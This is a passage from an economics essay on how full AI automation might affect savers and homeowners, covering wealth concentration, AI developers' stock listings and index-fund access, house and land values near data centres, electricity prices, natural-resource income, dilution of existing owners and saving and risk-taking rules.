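Wealth is somewhat less concentrated in other developed countries than in the United States, but Trammell and Patel note that it has been more concentrated than income in every place and period on record. Share ownership is rarer in most of the world than in the United States. In much of continental Europe, households keep much of their savings in bank deposits and rely on state pensions funded by taxes on current wages. Those pensions would need another source of money if wages collapsed. Dutch and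 Danish workers are better placed because their pension funds own shares around the world. In China, housing makes up most of household wealth. In India and most African countries, only a small minority of households own any shares.

Poor countries have also been able to gain from growth by catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries must develop new technology to keep growing, whereas poor countries can import existing machines and methods, which quickly makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that this catch-up growth ends when capital can easily replace labour. A large, underused workforce would then no longer be a reason to invest in a country, and incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per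 person that each country started with.

Suppose one country is ten times as rich as another. If the richer country grows by 2% a year and the poorer one by 6%, the gap closes in about 60 years. If both instead live on capital that grows by 30% a year, both become far richer, but the richer country remains ten times as rich as the other.

A country without AI firms could still have robot factories on its territory. Trammell and Patel expect such factories to be able to go almost anywhere, since they would not need skilled workers nearby. But a foreign-owned factory that employs nobody would pay no local wages, and its profits would go abroad. The government could tax it, but the owners could then build their next factory in a country with lower taxes. A fast-growing firm invests so much each year that it could soon move most of its capital this way.

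Oil, minerals and suitable land would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. But natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, so even if poor countries owned all of them, they would currently get no more than that share. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

The argument is about how far poor countries would fall behind, and it does not show that their people would become poorer than they are now. Like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AGI, they could go on producing what they produce today, as long as they could still get land, energy and materials. Catch-up growth would continue until labour lost its value, and in the meantime cheap AI advice might speed it up by helping people adopt methods that already work elsewhere. A country that bought foreign assets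 during those years would have them to live on once the economy was fully automated.

### Why fast-growing firms stay private

Trammell and Patel attribute the growth in private firms' share of US corporate capital since 2000 mainly to intangible assets such as software and unpublished research. A secret algorithm is harder for outsiders to value than a railway's locomotives, and explaining it publicly would destroy some of its value. Small investors cannot afford to investigate, so they offer less for the shares than a large fund that can. The company may therefore do better by selling to the fund and staying private.

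Suppose it costs $1 million to investigate an investment properly. That is 0.1% of a $1 billion investment, but a hundred times a $10,000 one. Larger investors can also afford better managers. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010 America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns, which rose with endowment size.

Such differences add up over time. Over 50 years, money that earns 10% a year grows 117-fold, while money that earns 7% grows 29-fold. An investor who started with 100 times as much as someone else and earned 10% while the other person earned 7% would end with about 400 times as much.

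New companies have partly offset this by making fortunes for founders and early employees who did not start out rich. Trammell and Patel expect that to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs and the systems' owners collect the reward. They also think companies would have less reason to list their shares. Firms pay to go public so they can raise money from more people, but if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else's savings would hardly justify the cost. AI could also have the opposite effect, by making secret technology easier to value or making it cheaper to pool small savings.

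The need for money can force even a secretive company to list on a stock exchange. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has about $900.9 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure. Few private investors could cover that amount. As long as AI development remains this expensive, developers have a strong reason to raise money from the public, even if they would prefer to keep some information secret.

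### Which AI developers savers can buy

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel used Elon Musk's company xAI as their example of an investment closed to ordinary savers. They wrote that an American could not buy it directly through a 401(k) but the sultan of Oman could. But savers can now own part of xAI through Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

Anthropic followed on November 19. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The sale raised roughly $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

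OpenAI is still private. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it lists, most savers can own part of it only through companies such as Microsoft.

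| Developer | Buying the shares | Nasdaq-100 funds | S&P 500 funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Through its parent, Alphabet | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Directly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Directly, since November 2026 | From December 21, 2026 | Late 2027 at the earliest |
| xAI | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 | Through SpaceX | Mid-2027 at the earliest |
| OpenAI | Not yet | Through Microsoft's stake | Through Microsoft's stake |

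The dates differ because each index has its own rules. The Nasdaq-100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. New companies used to wait months to join, but can now join after 15 trading days, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds that follow the Russell 1000, a broader index of large US companies, can also buy their shares within weeks.

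The S&P 500 is slower to add newly listed companies. Its managers require 12 months of trading and decided in June 2026 not to shorten this period for very large companies (Terzo, 2026, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*). A company must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly through accounting charges on convertible notes. Those losses would no longer count by late 2027, but Anthropic would still have to make a profit.

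Index membership gives savers only a small stake at first. Funds with more than $800 billion follow the Nasdaq-100, and market estimates suggest they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Parekh reports that JPMorgan expects them to buy more than $12 billion. On these estimates, someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own roughly $75 to $150 of Anthropic's shares.

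Individuals could also apply for shares in the offering itself. According to Randall, Anthropic planned to reserve 15% to 20% of these shares for individuals, compared with the usual 5% to 10% in large technology listings. But the whole offering was only about 7.5% of the company, judging by its later market value and share price, so the portion for individuals would have been between 1% and 1.5% of Anthropic. When SpaceX listed, individuals tried to buy more than $100 billion of its shares, more than the entire offering.

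Wider access can also mean higher prices. According to an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, individual investors are less sensitive to price than institutions, so banks can charge more for shares when they rely on individuals to buy them (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). Nasdaq-100 funds have even less choice about price, because they must buy any stock that enters the index at the market price.

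### How much growth came before the listing

Ordinary savers missed Anthropic's fastest growth. Randall reports that its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The nine-month figure is about 800 times the revenue for all of 2023. Another 800-fold rise would take it to about $27 trillion, nearly as much as the US economy now produces in a year. The company could grow that much only if the economy also became vastly larger.

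Whoever held Anthropic's shares in 2023 could gain from all of the company's growth since then, while the public could gain only from growth after the shares began trading publicly. The company was already worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). However, early investors took a much greater risk that the company would fail, and revenue is not the same as value to shareholders.

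The shares closed at $97 on the first day of trading, fell below $83 by November 25 and reached $121.04 on December 3, which valued the company at $1.58 trillion. Before the listing, analysts at the research firm Morningstar had estimated that a share was worth $92, with a range of $25 to $188 depending on how the business develops. A buyer at $121 would lose about four fifths of their money if the low estimate proved right.

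Savers may not need to own the developers to share in the gains from AI. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from new technologies has historically gone to the owners of things that become more useful alongside them. Railways enriched the people who traded goods by rail more than the people who built the lines. Part of Anthropic's promised spending on computing will go to listed companies that index funds already hold, and one contract commits $120.5 billion to SpaceX. But Trammell and Patel add that developers still tend to capture more than the average firm does, and that the infrastructure that gains the most is often owned by firms founded with the new technology in mind, which index funds may not hold yet.

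## What would happen to the value of houses and land

Many families with few shares own a home, so their prospects under full automation depend heavily on the price of an ordinary house. A fixed supply does not make land valuable, though it makes land look safe to hold when machines can produce almost everything else. Bare land also accounts for very little of what most home buyers pay.

### Why some sites earn rent

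Economists still explain land rent much as David Ricardo did in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He imagined three grades of farmland that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (an old measure of volume) for the same spending on labour and equipment. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. When a growing population needs more grain, farmers start to plough the second grade. The owner of the best land can then charge 10 quarters, because a tenant who pays that still keeps 90, the same as he would get by farming the second grade for free. Once farmers need the third grade too, rent rises to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second grade.

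The rent on a site is what it yields beyond the worst site in use. A site's advantage can come from location as well as fertility, so a shop on a busy street pays more rent than one on an empty road.

Better technology can reduce rent. In another of Ricardo's examples, four equal investments in farmland yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain, for a total of 340. The rent is 60 quarters, because the first three yield 30, 20 and 10 more than the last. Then an improvement in farming adds 25 quarters to each. If people still want only 340 quarters, farmers can drop the least productive investment and harvest 345 from the other three. These now yield 125, 115 and 105, so the rent falls by half, to 30 quarters, even though the country is richer.

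Ricardo expected rent to recover only after cheap food had let the population grow enough to need the abandoned land again. Under full automation, robots and data centres could have the same effect as population growth, since they also take up land and use energy. Landowners would gain if the growing number of machines raised demand for land faster than land-saving technology reduced it.

### What the price of a house includes

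Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is among the worst assets to own if AI transforms the economy, because it isn't used to make or run computers and robots and isn't a luxury that the very rich will compete for. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but not the prices of the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

The median US house costs $411,000, which would also buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana at about $920 an acre. At that price, a quarter-acre suburban plot would cost $230. The rest of the $411,000 pays for the building and for being near employers, schools and friends. Trammell and Patel expect buyers to value both less. If robots can build better houses cheaply, buyers won't pay much for an old one, and people without jobs have no reason to pay extra to live near work.

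Suppose the building accounts for $250,000 of the price today. The table shows what would happen if the building and the location each lost half their value while pasture became a hundred times as expensive.

| Part of the price | Today | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| Nearness to people and jobs | $161,000 | $80,000 |
| Quarter-acre at the price of pasture | $230 | $23,000 |
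| Whole house | $411,000 | $228,000 |

The owner would lose more than two fifths of the home's value. Pasture would have to become about 900 times as expensive to make up for the other losses.

The most doubtful assumption here is that location will lose value. People who no longer commute might spread out, which would make central sites cheaper. But with more money and free time, they might also pay more to live near friends, family and good restaurants. When Patel repeated the argument about houses in a June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, he made an exception for this kind of demand. If Imas is right that people will keep paying for human company and services, a house in a lively town could hold its value much better than one valued mainly for its short drive to an office park.

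### Where machines would want land

AI companies increasingly build data centres where few people live. Large ones due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from the centre of a major city, 26% further out than those of 2026, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* The typical large data centre in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, compared with 116 in 2017.

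Power plants can need even more space. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists a 300-megawatt solar farm in Texas that covers 2,300 acres. At the Montana price, that much land would cost $2.1 million, about as much as five median houses. A family that traded a median house for pasture at that price would own enough land for a solar farm of nearly 60 megawatts, but the trade would pay off only if a developer wanted to build there.

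Most landowners will never get such an offer. About 92% of US counties have no data centre, and two counties in northern Virginia contain about 19% of those mapped, according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026). *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) reports that land in established data centre markets such as Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia sells for far more than in newer ones such as Iowa and Indiana, and attributes the difference to fibre-optic cables, available power, permits, nearby customers and room to expand. Ricardo similarly explained why more fertile farmland earned higher rent.

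House prices have nonetheless risen in counties where data centres grew. Companies choose sites for reasons that may also affect house prices, so Alvarez and colleagues used only the data centre growth they could predict from older features of each county, such as its distance from long-distance fibre cables, combined with the growth of data centres abroad. House prices rose more in counties with more of this predicted growth. Alvarez and colleagues again found a sustained rise when they revised their method.

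The rise in house prices near data centres is weaker evidence than it seems that homeowners would gain under full automation. The data centres also brought construction work, new businesses and higher wages, so part of the rise probably came from the value of living near jobs, which full automation would eliminate. The first version of the study also covers only the years up to 2020, before the AI boom.

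Results for individual neighbourhoods are mixed, but so far data centres have neither ruined typical homeowners nearby nor made them rich. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports higher prices closer to the facilities in northern Virginia, but this may be because homes and data centres are both more valuable near good roads and busy business districts. Liu's *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026) compared homes within 1.5 miles of a new data centre in Virginia or Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect on prices was too small to distinguish from zero. The National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, also sees no evidence of weaker housing markets in counties with many data centres (*Is there a data center effect on real estate?*).

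### Electricity prices near data centres

Data centres also compete with households for electricity. They used about 4.5% of the US supply in 2024, and projections for 2030 range from 9% to 17%. Yet Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centres lowered the average household's electricity price by 6% from 2019 to 2024. They also estimated that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity reduced residential prices by about 0.4%.

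Much of an electricity bill pays for power lines and power stations, which cost roughly the same however much electricity they deliver, so a large new customer who shares those costs can lower everyone else's bills. This works only while the grid has spare capacity or companies can add more cheaply, and Watten and colleagues warn that future supply constraints could reverse the effect. They also estimate the effect indirectly, by predicting data centre growth from the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, which is a fairly weak predictor.

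Alvarez and colleagues found the opposite effect in their county data, with electricity prices rising some years after the data centres began to grow. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects in Texas, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay nearly $200 more a year.

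Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of that increase, and charges for transmission lines caused the rest. Wholesale electricity works rather like Ricardo's farmland. As demand rises, grid operators turn to more expensive power stations, the most expensive one in use sets the price, and the owners of cheaper ones keep the difference. When Zhou and colleagues allowed companies to build new gas plants near the data centres, the increase shrank to 0.92 cents. AI's effect on household bills therefore depends a great deal on how easily companies can add supply.

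### How much owners of natural resources could earn

In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) report that less than 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and that this share has shown no trend for half a century. They count farmland, timber, minerals and fossil fuels but not urban land, so the figure leaves out the value of living near other people. Trammell and Patel say the share would be much higher if it included urban land.

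Suppose resource owners' share of income today is 5%, or $5 of every $100, and the economy grows tenfold. The table shows what they would receive out of the later $1,000.

| Natural resource share after growth | Resource owners' income | Increase | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | 2 times as high | About 3.5 |
| 5% | $50 | 10 times as high | 1 |
| 20% | $200 | 40 times as high | About 0.6 |

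Even if resources' share of income fell to 1%, their owners would earn twice as much as today, though they would fall far behind the owners of machines. But if the price of pasture rose fortyfold, the quarter-acre of land under the median house would be worth only about $9,200 at that price. The largest gains would go to people who own large areas, mineral rights or unusually good sites.

The last column measures how easily labour and machines can take the place of natural resources. Eden and Kuruc use the same kind of formula that describes the division of income between capital and labour:

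s/(1 − s) = [(1 − a)/a] × (E/G)^p

Here s is the natural resource share, E is the quantity of resources, G is the combined quantity of labour and capital, and a is the weight on G. The elasticity is again 1/(1 − p). The values in the table assume that G grows tenfold while E stays fixed, and that better technology accounts for the rest of the growth in output. The resource owners' share rises if the elasticity is below 1, because resources become a bottleneck, and falls if it is above 1.

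Labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of land, timber and other resources since 1970, yet the share of income going to resources has not changed much. Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs has been close to 1. If resources became half as plentiful relative to those inputs, the elasticity would have to be below about 0.25 for the resource share to reach 30%. But Eden and Kuruc have little confidence in applying their result to populations much larger than today's, and trillions of robots would resemble such a population.

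Machines could save land by building upward. Ricardo considered a farmer who invests £1,000 in a plot and harvests 100 quarters of grain, then invests another £1,000 in the same plot and harvests 85 more. The landlord can charge the difference of 15 quarters as rent. The same reasoning applies to adding a second floor of servers. If it were as productive as the ground floor, extra demand would not raise the rent. If cooling and power became harder with each floor, the rent would rise. Data centres in orbit would also limit rents. Once they were profitable, no site on the ground could rent for more than its advantage over orbit was worth.

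Trammell and Patel think new technology may let a lot of capital operate in space or international waters. They presume that the resource share will eventually approach 100% if civilisation fills the world with solar panels and robot factories, but say it may stay low for a long time before that. The share was much higher in the distant past than it is now, and its long decline helped end the dominance of landowning aristocracies. A family that bought land to benefit from its eventual scarcity might have to wait for generations.

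### What Imas and Trammell expect to stay scarce

How scarce land becomes also depends on what people want to buy. In the interview with Patel, Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, again said that human involvement would stay scarce, even in jobs where machines do most of the tasks. For example, patients might pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, still expects most spending to go to new machine-made goods. He suggested that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people would get enough horses, yurts and yogurt and spend nearly all their money on singers. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

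If Trammell is right, demand for new machine-made goods could keep raising demand for computing, and therefore for energy and sites. Computing has historically become cheaper very quickly, and Trammell describes its value as halving every 18 months. Patel pointed out that this may be changing, since Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. Imas said the crucial question is how many new uses people find for computing.

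A few people might want unlimited resources. Trammell mentioned people who compete for political or religious influence, and utilitarians who would use the energy of whole stars to create happy minds. Their demand would eventually make energy and matter scarce, even if most people were satisfied. But it would barely raise the price of a house in Kansas City unless someone needed the land under it.

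### Who gains when land becomes scarce

Higher land prices help people who own more land than they use and hurt people who own less. Suppose a tenant and an owner-occupier live in homes with a market rent of $15,000 a year, and each spends another $25,000 a year on everything else. If shares return 5% a year, the tenant needs $800,000 in shares to cover $40,000 of spending, while the owner-occupier needs $500,000 to cover $25,000.

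If rents then triple, the tenant needs $1.4 million in shares to provide $70,000 a year, while the owner-occupier still needs $500,000 in shares. A landlord with one such property collects an extra $30,000 a year. The owner-occupier's home is worth more, but they can spend the gain only by borrowing against the house or moving somewhere cheaper. Their children may also have to rent or buy at the new prices.

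If automation makes housing cheaper, tenants benefit, and homeowners without a mortgage can go on living in the same house. Someone who borrowed heavily to buy a house could end up owing more than it is worth. An ordinary home is therefore better as insurance against rising rents than as a claim on economic growth. It does not protect its owner against higher food or electricity prices, unless the owner can grow crops or install solar panels.

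### Whether AI systems could outbid people

Scarcity is one possible route to absolute disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and that prices could rise until many people could not afford necessities. If AI systems also used these resources more efficiently than people do, there would be economic pressure to divert them from human uses.

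Suppose an AI company can earn 50 cents from a kilowatt-hour after paying for its chips, while a household can afford at most 30 cents. The company could outbid the household, but it wouldn't need to while suppliers could keep building solar farms that produce electricity for 5 cents, because competition between them would keep the price near that level. If suppliers ran out of sites, materials or permission to build, the price could rise towards 50 cents and the household would have to do without.

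Food could become more expensive in the same way. A $3 loaf of bread might include 30 cents for natural resources. If those became forty times as expensive and nothing else changed, the loaf would cost $14.70. Someone whose income had grown tenfold with the economy could buy twice as many loaves as before, but someone whose income hadn't changed could buy only a fifth as many. Cheap robot labour would reduce the other $2.70, and farmers would look for ways to use less land, so the actual price would probably rise less.

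Kulveit and colleagues identify a real danger, but it depends on resources becoming a severe bottleneck. People with broad holdings of shares and land would receive part of the higher prices as income. Owners could also turn down higher bids and keep their property, as long as the law protects it and they can pay any taxes on it. The danger is greatest for tenants and people who live on fixed payments.

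### Taxes on valuable sites

A tax on land could force out owners who have a valuable site but little income, because the tax depends on what the highest-paying user would offer for the site, not on what the present owner earns from it. Economists often favour land taxes because owners cannot respond by producing less land or moving it abroad.

A retired owner with an income of $40,000 a year might have a plot that would rent to a data centre company for $50,000 a year. Without a tax, she can turn the company down and stay. An 80% tax on the site's rental value would cost her $40,000 a year, her entire income. The tax would also lower the plot's sale price. A buyer would keep only $10,000 a year after tax, so if investors required a 30% return, the plot would sell for about $33,000, compared with $167,000 without the tax.

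Governments could let owners postpone the tax until they sell or die, but high returns make postponement expensive. If the government charged 30% interest, ten years of unpaid tax would grow to $1.7 million, about ten times what the plot would be worth without any tax. Exempting a modest plot for each person's home would be simpler. If the most valuable sites were mainly used for data centres, factories and power plants, the exemption would reduce revenue only slightly.

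## Why owners' share could shrink while their wealth grows

Everyone who owns shares or land could get richer and still end up with a small part of all wealth. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that this is the likely outcome, even if humans own all the capital at the start and nobody takes it from them by force. He compares today's owners to Europe's landed aristocracy, which controlled most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance over the next one or two hundred years. Millidge thinks most people would probably live much better than they do now, but that the human wealth share (the fraction of all wealth owned by humans rather than AI systems) would likely shrink.

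### How new owners get in

Millidge starts with changes in what counts as capital. Before industrialisation it was mostly farmland, which had fairly predictable yields. Factories and railways were riskier, but they paid far more and people could keep building them, so industrialists who began with much less overtook the landowners. He expects something similar once the most valuable assets are computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Owners of older assets would have to notice the change in time, find a buyer and understand what they were buying instead.

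New capital can also make old capital worth less. Gârleanu and Panageas (2025), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, model an economy in which firms need blueprints to make products, and whoever owns a blueprint collects the profit from it:

Y = ZA^(1 − α)

profit per blueprint = α(1 − α)ZA^(−α)

If output grows with the square root of the number of blueprints, doubling that number raises output by 41% but cuts the profit from each old blueprint by 29%. Someone who owned only old blueprints would get poorer even as the economy grew, while someone who owned the same fraction of all blueprints, old and new, would earn 41% more.

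Millidge argues that no fund can own a slice of everything, which would be the obvious way for owners to keep their share. Index funds hold companies that are already large, and most savers cannot buy into private ones. Some of the fastest-growing companies also need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell much of their stake. Many early industrialists, for example, borrowed enough to buy one factory or mine, then built an empire from its profits.

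Pension funds do invest in private companies, through intermediaries who charge fees, but each fund gets only a small selection. Gârleanu and Panageas compared the returns of US public pension funds from 2003 to 2018. On listed shares, the funds earned between 4.7% and 7.3% a year, so $100 grew to between $199 and $288. On alternative investments such as private companies and property, they earned between 0% and 13.5% a year, so $100 grew to between $100 and $668. The average fund may have done well on these investments, but no fund had a way to make sure it earned the average return.

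Even owners of something everyone needs may not capture all the value it helps to create. Suppose humans owned all the computing power and rented it to independent AI firms. Three firms could earn $30, $60 and $100 from an hour of it. If the owners have to charge every firm the same price, they earn the most at $60, because two firms pay it, for a total of $120. The most productive firm keeps $40, which it can invest in capital of its own. Owners who knew what each firm could earn would charge them $30, $60 and $100, leaving the firms nothing.

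Millidge argues that landlords before industrialisation came close to charging that way because harvests were predictable and tenants had few alternatives. They couldn't do the same to industrialists, who had a much better idea than the landlords of what a factory would earn on a particular site. Competition among owners increases the leakage, since each has a reason to undercut the others' $60.

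Shareholders can also miss some of the gains from innovation even at companies they own, as Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) argue in *Left Behind*. New ideas come from people, who can bargain for part of what their ideas are worth but cannot sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet. They estimated the value of new inventions from how share prices moved when companies received patents. When inventions were worth more, stock market returns tended to be lower and inequality of wealth and income tended to rise. This is only a correlation, and the estimates leave out unpatented inventions and those of private companies.

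This evidence also concerns human inventors. A company can own an AI system and everything the system invents, but it cannot own an employee's future ideas. Full automation might therefore remove one of the main ways existing owners lose share, which is why Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes to become rarer, while Millidge expects them to become more common.

### How small losses compound

Millidge next argues that the losses add up. If the old owners lose even 1% to newcomers in one round of growth, they lose another 1% in the next, and eventually they have almost nothing left. How long this takes depends on what the 1% refers to.

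Suppose the stock of capital doubles in every round and the old owners begin with all of it. If they lose 1% of all their capital to new owners each round, their share halves in about 69 rounds. If they lose 1% of the gain on their capital instead, $100 becomes $199 rather than $200, and their share takes about 138 rounds to halve.

| What the old owners lose each round | Rounds until their share halves | Share after 20 rounds | Wealth after 20 rounds |
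|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the gain on their capital | 138 | 90% | 950,000 times as high |
| 1% of their whole stock | 69 | 82% | 860,000 times as high |
| 50% of the gain on their capital | 2.4 | 0.3% | 3,300 times as high |

Twenty doublings would make the economy about a million times as large. At either 1% rate, the original owners would still have more than four fifths of it, so Millidge exaggerates when he writes that keeping ownership is essentially impossible without capturing 100% of the gains. But with 50% leakage, every $100 they own grows to only $150 while the economy doubles, so their share falls by a quarter with each doubling even though their wealth grows by half. Millidge thinks existing owners probably keep less than half of new value today, but he gives no measurements.

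If total capital grows at a rate g each year and a fraction m of the gain leaks, the old owners' share changes each year by a factor of

[1 + (1 − m)g]/(1 + g)

If half the gain leaks, owners' share halves in 70 years at 2% growth and in less than six years at 30% growth. In both cases, the economy is roughly four times as large by then. Faster growth makes the share fall sooner, but a given increase in the size of the economy reduces it by about the same amount at either rate.

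All this assumes that no money flows back from the newcomers to the old owners, but newcomers also buy things, pay rent and may pay taxes. If the old owners lost half the gain on their own capital but received a tenth of the gain on the newcomers' capital, their share of the economy would stop falling at one sixth. That is much less than they started with, but it would stay at one sixth however large the economy became.

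Leakage can also exceed the whole gain, leaving people worse off in absolute terms. In Chen's example, a sudden improvement in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. The model allows repeated jumps of this kind. After five, total consumption would be 7.6 times as high, while the household would consume less than a quarter of what it originally did. Most of that loss would come from wages, though, so the example describes a worker's prospects better than a shareholder's.

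Shareholders have already experienced something like Millidge's leakage. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, compared dividends with economic growth in 16 countries over the twentieth century. After inflation, the US economy grew by 3.3% a year, but dividends per share grew by only 0.6%. New companies produced much of the growth, and old companies issued more shares, so each existing share's portion of total profits shrank. For every share that existed at the end of 1925, there were about 5.5 by the end of 2001.

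If an American had spent every dividend for a hundred years, the income from their shares would have risen by about 80% while the economy grew 26-fold. Relative to the economy, that income would have fallen by 93%.

Dividend growth trailed economic growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year in countries that escaped major war damage, and by 4.1 points in those that did not, where rebuilding took a lot of new capital. Bernstein and Arnott warn that rapid technological change could hurt shareholders in the same way, because it can also make factories worthless. They were writing soon after the dot-com crash, against investors who had expected new technology to make profits grow faster than the economy. The comparison with war is suggestive, but it does not measure how rapid technological change affects dividends.

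Young and fast-growing firms generally issue new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders, while mature firms typically buy some back, according to MSCI's *Every Share Counts*. An AI boom led by young companies would therefore probably cause more dilution than usual.

Dilution does not always make shareholders poorer. When a company sells new shares at a fair price to build a robot factory, its old shareholders own a smaller percentage of a more valuable company. Their share of total wealth shrinks because other people supplied the money for the growth. The old shareholders could have supplied some of it themselves if they had not spent their dividends.

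### Owners who spend and owners who save

US shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation over the twentieth century, about twice the growth rate of the economy. An owner who reinvested every dividend and paid no taxes or fees would have seen the holding grow to about 650 times its original value. The only difference for the owner whose holding fell 93% relative to the economy was that this owner spent the dividends.

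An owner's part of all wealth grows or shrinks at the rate

r − c − G

where r is the return, c is now the fraction of the holding that the owner spends each year, and G is the growth rate of total wealth. An owner keeps pace by spending no more than r − G. The table works this out from Bernstein and Arnott's figures, using the growth of each economy as a stand-in for the growth of its wealth.

| Twentieth century, yearly rates after inflation | Return on shares | Growth of the economy | Most an owner could spend and keep pace |
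|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.6% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Germany | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 4.2% | 4.2% | Nothing |
| Average of 16 countries | 5.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Taxes and fees would lower every figure in the last column. A Japanese shareholder had to reinvest everything just to keep up, and an Italian one would have fallen slightly behind even after doing the same.

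The very rich spend little of what they own. Gârleanu and Panageas followed the 200 richest Americans on the Forbes list from year to year and found that their wealth grew about two percentage points more slowly than the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested. They suggest that spending could account for the difference.

Newcomers still passed many of them. Among self-made people who had joined the Forbes 400 within the previous five years, 23% were already in the top 150 and only 21% were in the bottom 50. Their fortunes had jumped, as happens when a new company suddenly becomes valuable, rather than grown gradually through careful saving.

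Under full automation, all these rates could be much higher. Suppose a family earns 30% a year and spends 10% of its wealth, while total wealth grows by 25%. With continuous compounding, the family's wealth grows 16-fold in 14 years, but its share of the total halves. If the family instead spent its entire return, its income would stay constant, like that of the owner in the formula W = c/r, and its share would halve in less than three years.

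Keeping up need not involve much sacrifice, however. A household with $1 million that spends $40,000 a year uses 4% of its wealth. If its wealth grows tenfold and its spending doubles, it uses only 0.8%. Someone rich enough could live comfortably while reinvesting nearly all of their returns. Households with small holdings would fall behind because they need most of their returns to live on.

Trammell and Patel see this as a reason for inequality to keep growing. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would settle at a high level. But if some people persistently save more than others, their share of total wealth keeps rising. Under full automation, rising wages would no longer correct this.

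The process is slow if the differences are small. If two families start with equal fortunes and earn equal returns, the one that spends one percentage point less of its wealth each year will be 2.7 times as rich after a century. Many family fortunes don't last that long, because an heir spends the money. Trammell and Patel expect more families to prevent this with trusts that pay their descendants an income but limit how quickly they can spend the capital. Charitable foundations could also outgrow most people's wealth. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if they earned 30%.

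### How much risk to take

A patient owner can still fall behind by taking too little risk, or lose nearly everything by taking too much. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a measure on which each doubling is equally valuable and losing everything is infinitely bad.

The Kelly stake for an even-money bet, which pays back the stake plus an equal amount if it wins, is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the bet wins 60% of the time, that is 20% of the gambler's wealth. The table shows the results for a gambler who starts with $100, makes this bet 100 times and wins 60.

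| Part of wealth staked each time | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 5% | $240 |
| 20% (the Kelly stake) | $750 |
| 50% | $3 |
| 100% | Nothing |

The gambler who stakes half their money each time goes nearly broke, even though the bet is strongly in their favour. A win followed by a loss turns $100 into $150 and then $75, and 60 wins are not enough to make up for 40 losses. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result over all possible runs, but only because of the tiny chance of winning 100 times in a row, since a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

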